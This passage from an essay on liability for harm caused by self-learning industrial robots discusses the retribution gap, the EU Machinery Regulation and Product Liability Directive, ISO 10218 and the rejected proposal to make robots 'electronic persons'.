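When an industrial robot harms someone, people may want more than someone to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. Similarly, the engineers who trained the robot might owe the victim's family a visit and a full account of what happened, even if no one could fairly blame them. John Danaher describes a related danger, which he calls a retribution gap. People who want to punish someone but have no suitable target may pick an unsuitable one.

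### Rules for robots that change

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive for new robots on 20 January 2027. For machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation requires the maker's risk assessment to cover hazards from the intended evolution of that behaviour that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Where appropriate, such a machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

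These rules rest on the assumption that a maker can limit what a machine does without predicting each move. That is a sensible reply to Matthias's second premise, though "defined task" is much clearer for Arm 3 than for an Arm 4 that takes orders in words. A display that reads "stopped: person in area" would presumably meet the requirement to communicate "why", so the requirement does not commit the EU to the view that robots have reasons of their own.

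An outside body must assess any system that uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure a safety function. If Arm 3's learned policy only chooses grips, and a conventional circuit stops the arm when someone comes near, the policy does not seem to trigger that requirement. It is also debatable whether behaviour is still "self-evolving" once engineers have frozen the policy.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs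 a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Suppose Arm 3 keeps learning after delivery, starts swinging wide, bends a fixture and breaks a worker's arm. Under the directive, the worker must show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. That control can continue for years after delivery, and liability doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer foresaw the particular swing. The worker can claim for his injury, but the factory can't claim for its fixture because the directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes.

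Another defence could bring back a version of the gap. A manufacturer may avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence in some circumstances. Makers of arms like Arm 4 might try to rely on it, but they would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is harder than showing that their own engineers missed it.

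The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, divides control between the arm's maker and the integrator. It replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", since an arm with a soft cover and a strict force limit is still dangerous if the integrator fits it with a knife. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who reaches the controller can change how the arm moves. ISO can't enforce the standard, but courts may treat it as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

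### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, stating in a resolution on liability for AI that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the new Product Liability Directive grants it.

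The proposal did not depend on robots having minds. Companies are legal persons, and few people think a company feels anything. So granting Arm 4 the status would not show that it was an agent in the philosophers' sense.

Legal personality would also affect whether a robot could legally be someone's agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard American definition of agency as a consensual relationship between two persons, in which one acts on the other's behalf and under the other's control. They argue against applying agency law directly to software that books trips or sells goods, because engineers can limit what software is able to do, whereas human agents respond to incentives and penalties. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, such as loyalty to the user. On their approach, the operator who types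 an order to Arm 4 has not appointed a representative, even if the exchange looks like delegation.

Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that making robots "electronic persons" would let firms use them as shell companies, keeping the profits from a robot while the robot bore the liability. A robot arm owns nothing, so a fund or an insurer would have to pay an injured worker with money that people had paid in. Legislators can require insurance for robots without making them persons, as most countries already do for cars.
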